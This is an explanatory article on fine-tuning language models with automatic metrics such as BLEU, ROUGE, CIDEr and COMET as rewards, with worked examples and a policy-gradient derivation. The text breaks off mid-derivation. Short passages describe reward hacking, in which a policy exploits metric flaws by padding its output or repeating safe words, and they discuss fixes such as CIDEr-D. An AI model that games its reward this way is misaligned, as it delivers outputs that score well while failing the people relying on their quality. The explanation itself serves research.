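# Automatic text metrics as rewards for fine-tuning language models without human labels

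## Scoring a model's own text and training on the score

Reinforcement learning on automatic metrics fine-tunes a language model using scores from a program that rates the quality of a text without a person judging it. The model writes an output, the metric scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Common examples of these metrics are BLEU for translation, ROUGE for summaries and CIDEr for image captions. All three measure how much an output overlaps with a reference text, an example answer written by a person or another model. Researchers built these metrics to compare finished systems and later used them for training because they can score as many outputs as training requires, although people still wrote many of the references.

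### How a language model writes and learns

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

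Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each input, the model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, called a policy in reinforcement learning.

To generate text, the program picks a token at each step and appends it. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so the same article can yield different summaries on different runs. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. It does not always find the most probable whole text, because a slightly less probable token early on can be followed by a much more probable continuation.

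The usual way to train such a model is cross-entropy training. It takes a reference text $y^*$ and makes each of its tokens more probable, given the reference tokens before it, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) trained models to write headlines for news sentences. In one sentence, the Greek prime minister warns that the country will risk bankruptcy unless it takes radical measures, and the reference headline is "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action". Cross-entropy training raises the probability of "greece" as the first word, of "risks" after "greece", of "bankruptcy" after "greece risks", and so on, without the model generating any text of its own.

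### Exposure bias and objective mismatch

Ranzato and colleagues had two complaints about this procedure. The first, which they named exposure bias, was that the model only continues correct text in training but has to continue its own output in use. If the headline model opens with "greece warns", it must go on from a phrase that training may never have covered, and they argued in 2015 that errors then accumulate quickly.

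Exposure bias is well known, but how much damage it does is less clear. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a model trained on Wikipedia continue openings taken from either real text or its own text, and compared the quality and diversity of the continuations. If exposure bias were serious, the real openings should have led to much better results. The ratio between the two conditions stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 on five measures, and it did not rise meaningfully as the openings grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Even compared with openings whose word order had been scrambled, intact text had an advantage of only about 6 to 10 per cent on BLEU.

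Long chains of reasoning may be a harder case. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on worked solutions from a much larger one. They compared the small model's next-token predictions after its own text with those after the larger model's text, and the gap widened as the text got longer. This gap does not itself show that the answers got worse, but an early mistake can plausibly do more harm in a calculation than in an encyclopaedia article.

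The cure for exposure bias is to train on text the model has written, which can be done without a metric, so exposure bias alone is no reason to use one. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), for example, uses on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and a teacher model supplies a target for each next token instead of a score for the finished text.

The other complaint, objective mismatch, is the one that leads to metrics. Cross-entropy training works token by token, whereas researchers judge the finished text with a score such as BLEU or ROUGE. Suppose the reference headline is "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action" and the model favours "without radical action greece risks bankruptcy". The model's headline is just as good, but cross-entropy training gives it no credit and pushes probability towards the reference wording. ROUGE-2, which counts how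 many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output, finds four out of five and gives 0.8. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, made the same point about longer texts. An article has many valid summaries, and ROUGE allows for some of that variation, while the likelihood of one reference allows for none. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, added that likelihood training does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms.

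The main experiment supports the complaint. Training on ROUGE-2 raised the ROUGE-2 score from 13.01 to 16.22, while training on BLEU raised it only to 15.1. On BLEU, the model trained on BLEU scored 9.32, the cross-entropy model 8.16, and the model trained on ROUGE-2 just 5.80, which is worse than no reinforcement learning at all. A likely reason is that ROUGE-2, as used there, measures how much of the reference the output covers, while BLEU measures how much of the output the reference supports. Training therefore closes the mismatch for the metric used as the reward, but can widen it for another. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in dialogue summaries, where rewarding only similarity of meaning, as measured by the neural metric BERTScore, tended to reduce the overlap in wording.

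### Maximising the expected score

The remedy is to make the score itself the thing that training raises. In symbols, training looks for the parameters that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(y, y^*)\,\big]$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ pairs each input with a reference. The policy writes an output for an input, and the metric $r$ scores that output against the reference. $J$ is the average score over all inputs and all outputs the policy might write, with each output weighted by its probability. For the summariser, $r$ is ROUGE. *LexLattice* (2026), a system that summarises documents by selecting paragraphs from them, uses the mean of three ROUGE variants. Some metrics need no reference, so their reward depends only on the input and output.

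Maximising $J$ shifts probability towards outputs with higher scores. If the policy can write only three headlines, with ROUGE scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected score is 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.34. Moving 0.1 of probability from the worst headline to the best raises the expected score to 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.38, although the headlines themselves are unchanged.

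A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word headlines, too many to list, so training has to work from samples. Backpropagation, the standard tool for training neural networks, doesn't work through the sampling step. It traces the calculation backwards one step at a time to find how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, and this requires every step's output to change smoothly with its input. Cross-entropy training meets this condition because the reference tokens are fixed and the loss varies smoothly with their probabilities.

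A metric score fails the condition for two reasons. The first is that the model writes whole words. Suppose that after "greece" it gives "risks" a probability of 0.41 and "faces" 0.40. A tiny change in the parameters shifts these probabilities slightly, but greedy decoding still writes "risks" until "faces" overtakes it, and then the word changes abruptly. Sampling has the same problem, since each draw also yields a whole word. The second reason is that the metric is itself discontinuous. BLEU and ROUGE count matching n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, and these counts can only be whole numbers. For almost every small change in the parameters, the text and its score stay the same, so the slope is zero and backpropagation gets no signal. At the few points where the text does change, the score jumps and its slope is undefined.

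Ranzato and colleagues tried to solve part of the problem by feeding a weighted blend of the most probable words back into the model instead of one chosen word, because backpropagation can handle a blend. The loss was still cross-entropy, though, and compared with ordinary training, scores fell for headlines and captions and hardly moved for translation. Policy gradient methods, including the 2015 paper's own algorithm, MIXER, do work. They use a fact visible in the toy case: the average score varies smoothly with the probabilities, even though the score of any single headline is fixed. They raise the average by making well-scored samples more probable.

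### How this differs from neighbouring methods

Cross-entropy training and metric rewards can use the same data. For the headline-writing model, both need the news sentence and the reference headline. Cross-entropy training teaches the model to reproduce the reference, whereas a ROUGE reward only compares the model's own headline with it, so a headline that nobody has written before can still score high. In practice, the model is usually trained with cross-entropy first and then with reinforcement learning.

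Reinforcement learning on human preferences keeps the expected-reward objective but changes the source of the reward. People choose the best of two or more summaries of the same text. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its score replaces ROUGE. This method needs no reference text, but it takes a lot of human labour. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons and reported that their training data took thousands of labeller hours to produce.

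The Greek example shows why the labour is useful. The headline "greece avoids bankruptcy without radical action" contains three of the reference's five word pairs, so it gets a ROUGE-2 score of 0.6, even though it means nearly the opposite. Any attentive reader would reject it, and reward models can learn to detect such changes in meaning. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, their two reward models scored the unaltered version higher 92.9 and 97.2 per cent of the time.

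Metrics and reward models overlap, because some metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two do essentially the same job. On this account, the main difference is that metrics tend to cover narrow aspects of quality, while reward models have to handle many tasks at once.

Another method rewards correct answers and, like a metric, needs no human judge during training. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result of, say, a maths problem and gives a fixed reward $\alpha$ if it is right and 0 if it is not. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes this as a special case of the expected-reward objective, with $r$ equal to 1 when the output and reference answer are equivalent and 0 otherwise. The formula is the same as for ROUGE, but a checker tests for what the user wanted, a correct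 answer, while a ROUGE score of 0.8 shows shared wording, which may or may not mean the headline is good. A checker could not replace ROUGE for headlines, since no single headline is the correct one.

### From 2015 to 2026

Researchers first applied the method to small recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Ranzato and colleagues raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-to-English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) trained directly on CIDEr in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* and raised the best score on the public MSCOCO benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7. A year later, Paulus and colleagues applied the method to full news articles, using a ROUGE reward to raise ROUGE-1, the single-word version of the metric, from 38.30 to 41.16.

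The turn to human preferences came in 2019 with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues. They were interested in tasks for which programmed rewards are poor proxies for the real goal, and fine-tuned OpenAI's early large language model GPT-2 on some 5,000 human comparisons for writing style and 60,000 for summaries. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by selecting summaries for either ROUGE or a reward model's score. As they selected more strongly, the quality of the summaries, as judged by their labellers, stopped improving sooner with ROUGE than with the reward model, and at a clearly lower level.

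Researchers never entirely stopped using metrics as rewards. Gehrmann notes, for instance, a 2021 test of the neural metric BLEURT as a reward. But researchers in the two fields lost touch with each other's work, and by Gehrmann's count, fewer than a tenth of citations are from one field to the other.

Researchers have since returned to metrics to train large language models. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used plain BLEU to train models to follow general instructions, a task for which most researchers had long thought it unfit. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (January 2026) describes open translation models that Google's translation team trained on several scorers at once, including the neural metrics MetricX and AutoMQM, the much older character-overlap metric ChrF, and a general-purpose reward model. The ROUGE-trained paragraph selector of *LexLattice* dates from September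 2026, eleven years after the first headline experiments.

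## The metrics used as rewards, and the human judgement inside them

The older metrics count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference, and many of the newer ones use a neural network to compare meanings. Some of these networks were trained on human ratings, so using a metric as the reward does not always remove human judgement from training.

### BLEU

BLEU, introduced in 2002, is based on n-gram precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Repeating a common word can inflate this share, so BLEU counts each n-gram at most as often as it occurs in the reference, a rule called clipping. For example, if the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the output "the the the the the the" would have a single-word precision of 6/6 without this limit. With clipping, the precision is 2/6 because "the" occurs only twice in the reference.

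If $c_y(g)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the output $y$, and $c_{y^*}(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the reference $y^*$, the clipped precision for n-grams of length $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(c_y(g),\, c_{y^*}(g)\big)}{\sum_g c_y(g)}$$

The usual version of BLEU multiplies the precisions for lengths one to four, takes the fourth root (the geometric mean) and applies a brevity penalty:

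$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |y| \ge |y^*| \\ e^{\,1-|y^*|/|y|} & \text{if } |y| < |y^*| \end{cases}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a text in words. Without the penalty, a model could get a high precision by writing only the few words it is surest of.

In the output "the cat sat on a mat", five of the six words match the reference, as do three of the five word pairs, two of the four three-word sequences and one of the three four-word sequences. The output and reference are the same length, so there is no length penalty, and the score is $(5/6 \times 3/5 \times 2/4 \times 1/3)^{1/4} = 0.537$.

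The output "the cat sat on the dog" is false, yet it scores 0.760, with precisions of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. It scores this high because the changed word, "dog", comes last and so breaks only one n-gram of each length. The harmless "a" comes second to last, so it breaks two word pairs, two three-word sequences and two four-word sequences.

A fair paraphrase scores even lower. "A cat was sitting on the mat" shares four words, two pairs and one three-word sequence with the reference, but no four-word sequence, so one of the four precisions is 0 and their product is 0. Implementations often avoid this by smoothing, for example by adding 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for pairs and longer sequences. The paraphrase then gets 0.357, but the sentence about the dog gets 0.803, so the paraphrase is still wrongly ranked lower.

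The brevity penalty is also fairly mild. The fragment "the cat sat on" has four perfect precisions, so its final score is just the penalty, $e^{1-6/4} = 0.607$. This is higher than the score of the complete sentence "the cat sat on a mat".

These examples are a slightly unfair test of BLEU, which its inventors designed to score whole test sets. BLEU then adds up the matches over all sentences before computing the precisions, so a missing four-word match in one sentence hardly affects the score. But a reward has to score each sentence separately.

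### ROUGE, GLEU and CIDEr

ROUGE-N, the standard family of metrics for summaries, counts the same matches as BLEU but divides by the number of n-grams in the reference:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(c_y(g),\, c_{y^*}(g)\big)}{\sum_g c_{y^*}(g)}$$

ROUGE recall is the share of the reference that the output covers, so extra words cannot lower it. The output "the cat sat on the dog and the mat" contains every word of the reference and gets a perfect ROUGE-1 recall of 1. Many implementations therefore report an F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which falls when the output contains a lot of unmatched text. The choice matters more in training than in evaluation, because a model rewarded for recall alone can gain by padding its output.

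ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For the paraphrase, this is the four-word sequence "cat on the mat", so recall is 4/6, precision is 4/7, and the F-score is 0.615.

Google's neural translation system used GLEU as its reward instead of BLEU, because BLEU has undesirable properties on single sentences. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words, computes precision and recall, and takes the smaller of the two. The paraphrase contains 22 such n-grams and the reference 18, with 7 matches, so precision is 7/22, recall is 7/18, and GLEU is 0.318. An output with no four-word matches can still score above zero, and one that is too short has lower recall, so GLEU needs no brevity penalty.

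The table gives the scores of all four outputs against "the cat sat on the mat". BLEU is unsmoothed, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are recall, and ROUGE-L is the F-score.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on a mat | 0.537 | 0.833 | 0.600 | 0.833 | 0.611 |
| the cat sat on the dog | 0.760 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.778 |
| a cat was sitting on the mat | 0 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.615 | 0.318 |
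| the cat sat on | 0.607 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.556 |

Unlike BLEU, GLEU ranks the full sentence with "a" above the fragment. But every metric ranks the false sentence first or tied for first, and the paraphrase last or tied for last.

Researchers in grammar correction use the name GLEU for another metric. The input in their task is an English sentence that is already mostly right, so a system that changes nothing would get a high BLEU score. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of GLEU that subtracts a point for every n-gram that the output keeps from the input but the reference drops. Suppose the input is "she go to school" and the reference is "she goes to school". An output that copies the input matches three of the four words but loses a point for keeping "go", so its single-word precision is 2/4.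 The output "she went to school" also differs from the reference, but it gets 3/4 because it doesn't keep "go". The rest of the formula resembles BLEU, including the brevity penalty. Training on this reward raised the test set score from 52.75 to 53.98, and human raters also preferred the results to those of cross-entropy training.

CIDEr, a metric for image captions, addresses another weakness of word counting, which is that "the" counts as much as "mat". Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, gave each n-gram a weight equal to its frequency in the text times the logarithm of its rarity, where rarity is the total number of images divided by the number whose references contain the n-gram. An n-gram that occurs with every image gets a weight of $\log 1 = 0$. The weights for a text form a vector $\mathbf{g}^n$, and the score for n-grams of length $n$ is the average cosine similarity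 between the vector for the caption $y$ and those for its $m$ references $s_1, \dots, s_m$:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\mathbf{g}^n(y)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(y)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The full metric averages this over sequences of one to four words. Suppose the references for all 1,000 images contain "the", "a" and "on", while "cat" and "dog" each occur with 50 images, "sat" with 20 and "mat" with 10. On single words, "the cat sat on a mat" then scores 1.00, since it differs from the reference only in words with zero weight, and "the cat sat on the dog" scores 0.62. A reader would rank the two captions the same way, but this agreement depends on the mistake falling on a rare word. A missing "not" would probably lower the score very little.

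### Metrics that compare meaning

Counting n-grams gives no credit for synonyms. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A pre-trained neural network, BERT, turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it, and tokens with related meanings tend to get similar vectors. For each reference token, the metric finds the most similar token in the output, and recall is the average of these similarities. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ are the vectors of the reference tokens and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ those of the output tokens, all scaled to length 1, then

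$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$$

Precision averages the best match for each word in the output, and the F-score combines precision and recall. To use invented similarities, if the reference word "people" best matches "consumers" at 0.8, "like" matches "prefer" at 0.8, "foreign" matches "imported" at 0.9, and "cars" matches itself at 1.0, recall is the average, 0.875. Real scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version that spreads them out without changing their order.

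BERTScore applies a fixed formula to BERT's vectors, whereas a learned metric trains the network itself to predict human ratings. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, began with BERT and added a layer that turns BERT's summary of an output and a reference into one number. They had few human ratings, so they first trained the network on synthetic data. They made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by deleting words, having BERT fill in gaps, and translating passages into another language and back. The network learned to predict BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and other automatic signals for each pair of original and altered passages. They then trained it on human ratings of translations.

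BLEURT was tested on data from WMT, an annual competition for translation systems and metrics. The measure was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of translations that the metric and people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the 2017 translations into English, sentence-level BLEU reached an average of 0.324, the best version of BERTScore 0.580 and BLEURT 0.625. If there are no ties, BLEU agreed with people on about 66 per cent of pairs and BLEURT on about 81 per cent.

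COMET is a learned metric for translation that also uses the source sentence. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes a multilingual network that turns the tokens of the source, output and reference into vectors, a pooling layer that merges these into one vector per text, and a final network that predicts the quality score from the three. This may allow the metric to give a correct translation a high score even when the reference is worded differently. MetricX, one of the rewards for Google's TranslateGemma models, is also a pre-trained multilingual network fine-tuned on human ratings. According to *xCOMET* (2023), neural metrics such as COMET and BLEURT are consistently among those that agree best with human judgements of translation.

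Reference-free metrics score an output without a reference text. COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET, rates a translation from the source and output alone. For summaries, researchers can use an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reward is the probability that the summary follows from the article. This reward can penalise an invented fact that ROUGE would miss, but a summary consisting of one trivial true sentence would also get the full reward. A sentiment classifier needs only the output and can reward a model for writing positive film reviews, but it does not measure whether the reviews make sense.

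### What a reward needs beyond an evaluation score

Metrics became popular because they rank systems well, but that does not guarantee reliable scores for single texts. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.971 between BLEU and human ratings of the 16 German-to-English systems at WMT in 2018. For single sentences in the same language pair and year, Sellam and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of only 0.316 for BLEU and 0.442 for BLEURT. The two statistics are not directly comparable, and the 2018 sentence ratings were noisy. Still, a tau of 0.316 means that BLEU ranked about a third of pairs differently from human raters, compared with half for random guessing. Such errors largely cancel out over a test set of thousands of sentences.

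Random errors in a metric's scores mainly slow training down, because they can cancel out when training averages over many outputs. Averaging does not remove a consistent error, such as BLEU's low scores for paraphrases, so the model will steadily learn that bias.

Training also depends on differences in score between outputs for the same input. If the model writes eight translations of a sentence and all eight score 0, the scores contain no information about which translations to make more probable. Unsmoothed BLEU has this problem whenever none of the translations shares a four-word sequence with the reference.

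*CIDEr* illustrates how much harder it is for metrics to compare similar outputs. Vedantam and colleagues asked people which of two captions was closer to an image's reference captions, then checked how often each metric agreed. When one caption described a different image, CIDEr agreed 99.7 per cent of the time and four-gram BLEU 97.7 per cent. When two captioning systems had described the same image, agreement fell to 72.2 and 63.6 per cent. A metric used as a reward has to make the second kind of comparison, because the policy's samples are all attempts at the same input.

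The size of score differences also matters in training, because larger gaps have a stronger effect on the model. An evaluation metric can rank outputs correctly even if its scale is badly distorted. Gehrmann warns that metrics are often poorly calibrated, so equal gaps in score may not mean equal gaps in quality, and that benchmarks that check only the order miss this.

Speed is also a practical concern, because training needs a score for every sample at every step, whereas an evaluation runs only occasionally. Ordinary BLEU programs run on the main processor and score sentences one by one, while the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which handles many in parallel. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) moves the calculation to the GPU. It numbers only the distinct n-grams that occur in the current batch, because a table with a slot for every possible n-gram would be too large. With a vocabulary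 of 50,000 tokens, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token sequences. TensorBLEU then shifts the numbers for each text into a separate range, so that a single operation can count the n-grams of all texts without mixing them up.

For 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, this cut the calculation from 764 milliseconds with NLTK, a common Python library that runs on the main processor, to 19 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. Large language models usually take much longer than 764 milliseconds to write that much text, so the saving probably matters most for small ones. TensorBLEU compares token IDs instead of words, so its scores depend on how each model splits up text. Filipek recommends using it only for training and using a standard text-based program for published results. Learned metrics are slower because a neural network has to process every output.

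The last requirement is that the metric stay reliable when a model is optimized against it. An evaluation metric normally scores outputs from systems that did not train on it, while a reward scores outputs from a policy that is changing in whatever direction raises the score. The policy can learn to exploit any flaw it finds by chance, and models do this in training.

Vedantam and colleagues anticipated this in 2014 and proposed a more robust variant, CIDEr-D. The original metric reduced words to their stems, so captions weren't penalised for wrong verb forms. CIDEr-D removes this step. The original could also give higher scores to long captions that repeated a few safe words. CIDEr-D multiplies the similarity to each reference by $e^{-d^2/72}$, where $d$ is the difference in length, so a caption six words too long keeps 61 per cent of its score and one twelve words too long keeps 14 per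 cent. Since a model could still repeat safe words up to the right length, CIDEr-D also clips repeated n-grams, much as BLEU does. The new scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the old ones, which is good reason to think the changes did little harm, but the three repairs only cover weaknesses that the researchers had foreseen.

Learned metrics can also become unreliable without deliberate search, as the text they score moves away from their training data. Sellam and colleagues point out that translation systems improve over time, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to tell the best systems of 2019 apart. The outputs of a policy in training can shift much faster.

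### How much human labour is left

Every metric spares people the work of comparing the new model's outputs. How much other human work remains depends on the metric.

Most BLEU and ROUGE training uses human-written references, so people have to write the references but never have to judge an output. Papineni (2002) calls the references a "one-time startup expense", because researchers can reuse them for every later system. Headlines and published translations may require almost no extra work, because journalists and translators wrote them for other purposes. For captions, by contrast, Vedantam and colleagues recruited 683 people to write 50 descriptions for each of 1,000 images in one of their test sets. They had reason to collect so many, because in a pilot study ROUGE-1 matched human judgements on 63 per cent of caption pairs with one reference per image and on 77 per cent with five.

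If another model writes the references, people no longer write answers or judge them, though they may still supply the prompts. The training run itself uses no human labels, but it still depends on the human labour that went into the model that wrote the references. If that model is a chat assistant, its developers have usually trained it on answers that people wrote and preferences that people expressed, and a new model that learns to match its wording inherits some of the effects of that training.

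Learned metrics have the weakest claim to the phrase "without human labels", because they are trained on human labels. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained three versions of their metric, each on a different kind of human label. One used direct assessments, in which annotators rate each translation from 0 to 100. Another used the number of edits a person needs to correct the translation. The third used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework in which annotators, typically professional translators, mark and classify each error. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) lists WMT direct assessments from 2017 to 2019 as the training data for one version of COMET. WMT has since replaced direct assessments with other methods, but *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) notes that they are still the most plentiful data for training neural metrics.

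A learned metric can contain at least as much human judgement as a reward model. The largest BLEURT training set contained 147,691 rated translations, more than twice the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released for their summary reward models. The difference in hours of work may be proportionally smaller, because rating one sentence is probably quicker than comparing two summaries of a long post. A learned metric needs no new judgements, because people have already rated the outputs of earlier systems and anyone can reuse those ratings. A reference-free metric such as COMET-Kiwi also needs no references for the new training run.

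Classifiers are also trained on labelled data, but the labels usually don't measure the quality of generated text. An entailment model learns from pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailing, contradicting or neither. A sentiment classifier can learn from film reviews with star ratings, which the reviewers gave without intending them as training data. Nobody has to write a reference or rate generated text in either case, but the labels show only whether one sentence follows from another or whether a reviewer liked a film, not whether an output is a good summary or a good review.

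Even the simpler metrics depend partly on human ratings. Zhang and colleagues did not train BERTScore on them, but they used ratings from WMT 2016 to choose which layer of BERT supplies the vectors. Researchers also judge any new metric largely by how closely its scores match human ratings. "Without human labels" is therefore most accurate as a description of the training run, in which nobody labels the new model's outputs.

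### Metrics and reward models compared

To compare learned metrics with reward models as predictors of human judgements, Gehrmann tested COMET-Kiwi, a metric from 2022, on a benchmark for reward models. Each test item has two translations of the same text, and the task is to pick the one people rated higher. The hard pairs are those with similar ratings. The two strongest entries were general-purpose language models acting as judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Aya Expanse. COMET-Kiwi has only 550 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of hard pairs that each model judged correctly.

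| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 61.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 59.0 | 68.0 | 59.0 | 86.0 |

Gehrmann concludes that the small metric, COMET-Kiwi, does best overall when the output is not in English. It was six points ahead of GPT-4o for translation into Chinese and one point behind Aya Expanse for German. That is impressive for its size, and it needs little enough compute to score every sample in training. For translation into English, however, it was right only 59 per cent of the time, which is not far above chance, and it was 18 points behind GPT-4o on translation from Chinese. It would therefore be a poor guide to the close comparisons that a reward has to make in training a Chinese-to-English system. The large models are also from 2024,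 and newer ones may well do better.

For summaries, Gehrmann tested language models on a benchmark for metrics. The models judged whether an article supports its summary, using 7,793 examples that people had already judged. A metric trained on judgements from the same dataset correlated with people's answers at 0.59, while the best language model reached 0.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the two models with the largest reasoning budgets, agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time, although human raters agree only 73 per cent of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text. The trained metric may have had an unfair advantage because it could learn the habits of these annotators, which Gehrmann mentions as a possible explanation. The language models generally outperformed an entailment model, so they could still be useful for tasks where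 nobody has collected ratings.

The main argument for reward models is still their breadth. A chat assistant's reward model, for instance, also has to judge whether the assistant was right to refuse a request. Such judgements depend on the policies of the company that runs the assistant, so Gehrmann expects these reward models to transfer poorly between organisations. A translation metric is easier to share because organisations can agree more closely on what counts as a translation error.

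## Computing a gradient from a score that cannot be differentiated

Backpropagation cannot compute a gradient from any metric's score to the model's parameters, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the text and its score unchanged. Policy gradient methods avoid this problem by differentiating the probability of an output instead of its score. They differ mainly in how many outputs they sample, what they subtract from the scores and how much extra computation they need.

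### The policy gradient

For a single input $x$, the expected score is a sum over every output the policy could write. With $r(y)$ as shorthand for the metric's score of $y$ against the reference,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Changing the parameters changes how probable each text is, but not the score of any particular text. The scores are therefore constants, and the gradient of the sum is

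$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This formula contains no derivative of the metric, but it still runs over all possible outputs. Samples from the policy can estimate such a sum if each term carries the probability of its output as a weight, and these terms do not. The log-derivative identity puts the weight in. The derivative of $\log u$ is $1/u$, so by the chain rule

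$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Substituting this into the sum gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

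The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs. To estimate it, a program samples an output, scores it, and multiplies the score by the gradient of the output's log-probability. Backpropagation can compute that gradient because, once the text is fixed, its log-probability varies smoothly with the parameters. The score only multiplies the gradient, so the metric can be any program that returns a number, such as a word-counting formula or a neural network. Ronald Williams named this estimator REINFORCE in 1992.

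The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient is also a sum over tokens. Ranzato and colleagues point out that each token's term is almost identical to the gradient in cross-entropy training. The sampled word replaces the reference word as the target, and the reward multiplies the result. REINFORCE is in effect cross-entropy training on the model's own text, with each text weighted by its score.

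In the earlier example, the policy can write only three headlines, with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its expected score is 0.34. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per headline, and a softmax function turns these numbers into the probabilities. The exact gradient for each number is the headline's probability times the difference between its score and 0.34, which comes to −0.070, 0.018 and 0.052. A step along this gradient makes the worst headline less probable and the other two more probable.

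A single sample gives a much rougher estimate. If the policy draws the best headline, the estimate is (−0.30, −0.18, 0.48), which is several times too large and has the wrong sign for the middle headline. If it draws the worst headline, the estimate is (0.10, −0.06, −0.04), so the step makes the worst headline more probable. The average over many draws approaches the exact gradient, but each training step uses only a few.

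### Why subtracting a baseline helps

BLEU and ROUGE scores are never negative, so with raw rewards every sample gets a push upwards or none at all. A bad output becomes less probable only because the policy also draws better ones and pushes them up harder. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward lets training push bad samples down directly:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

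The expected gradient stays the same, because the term that contains $b$ averages to zero:

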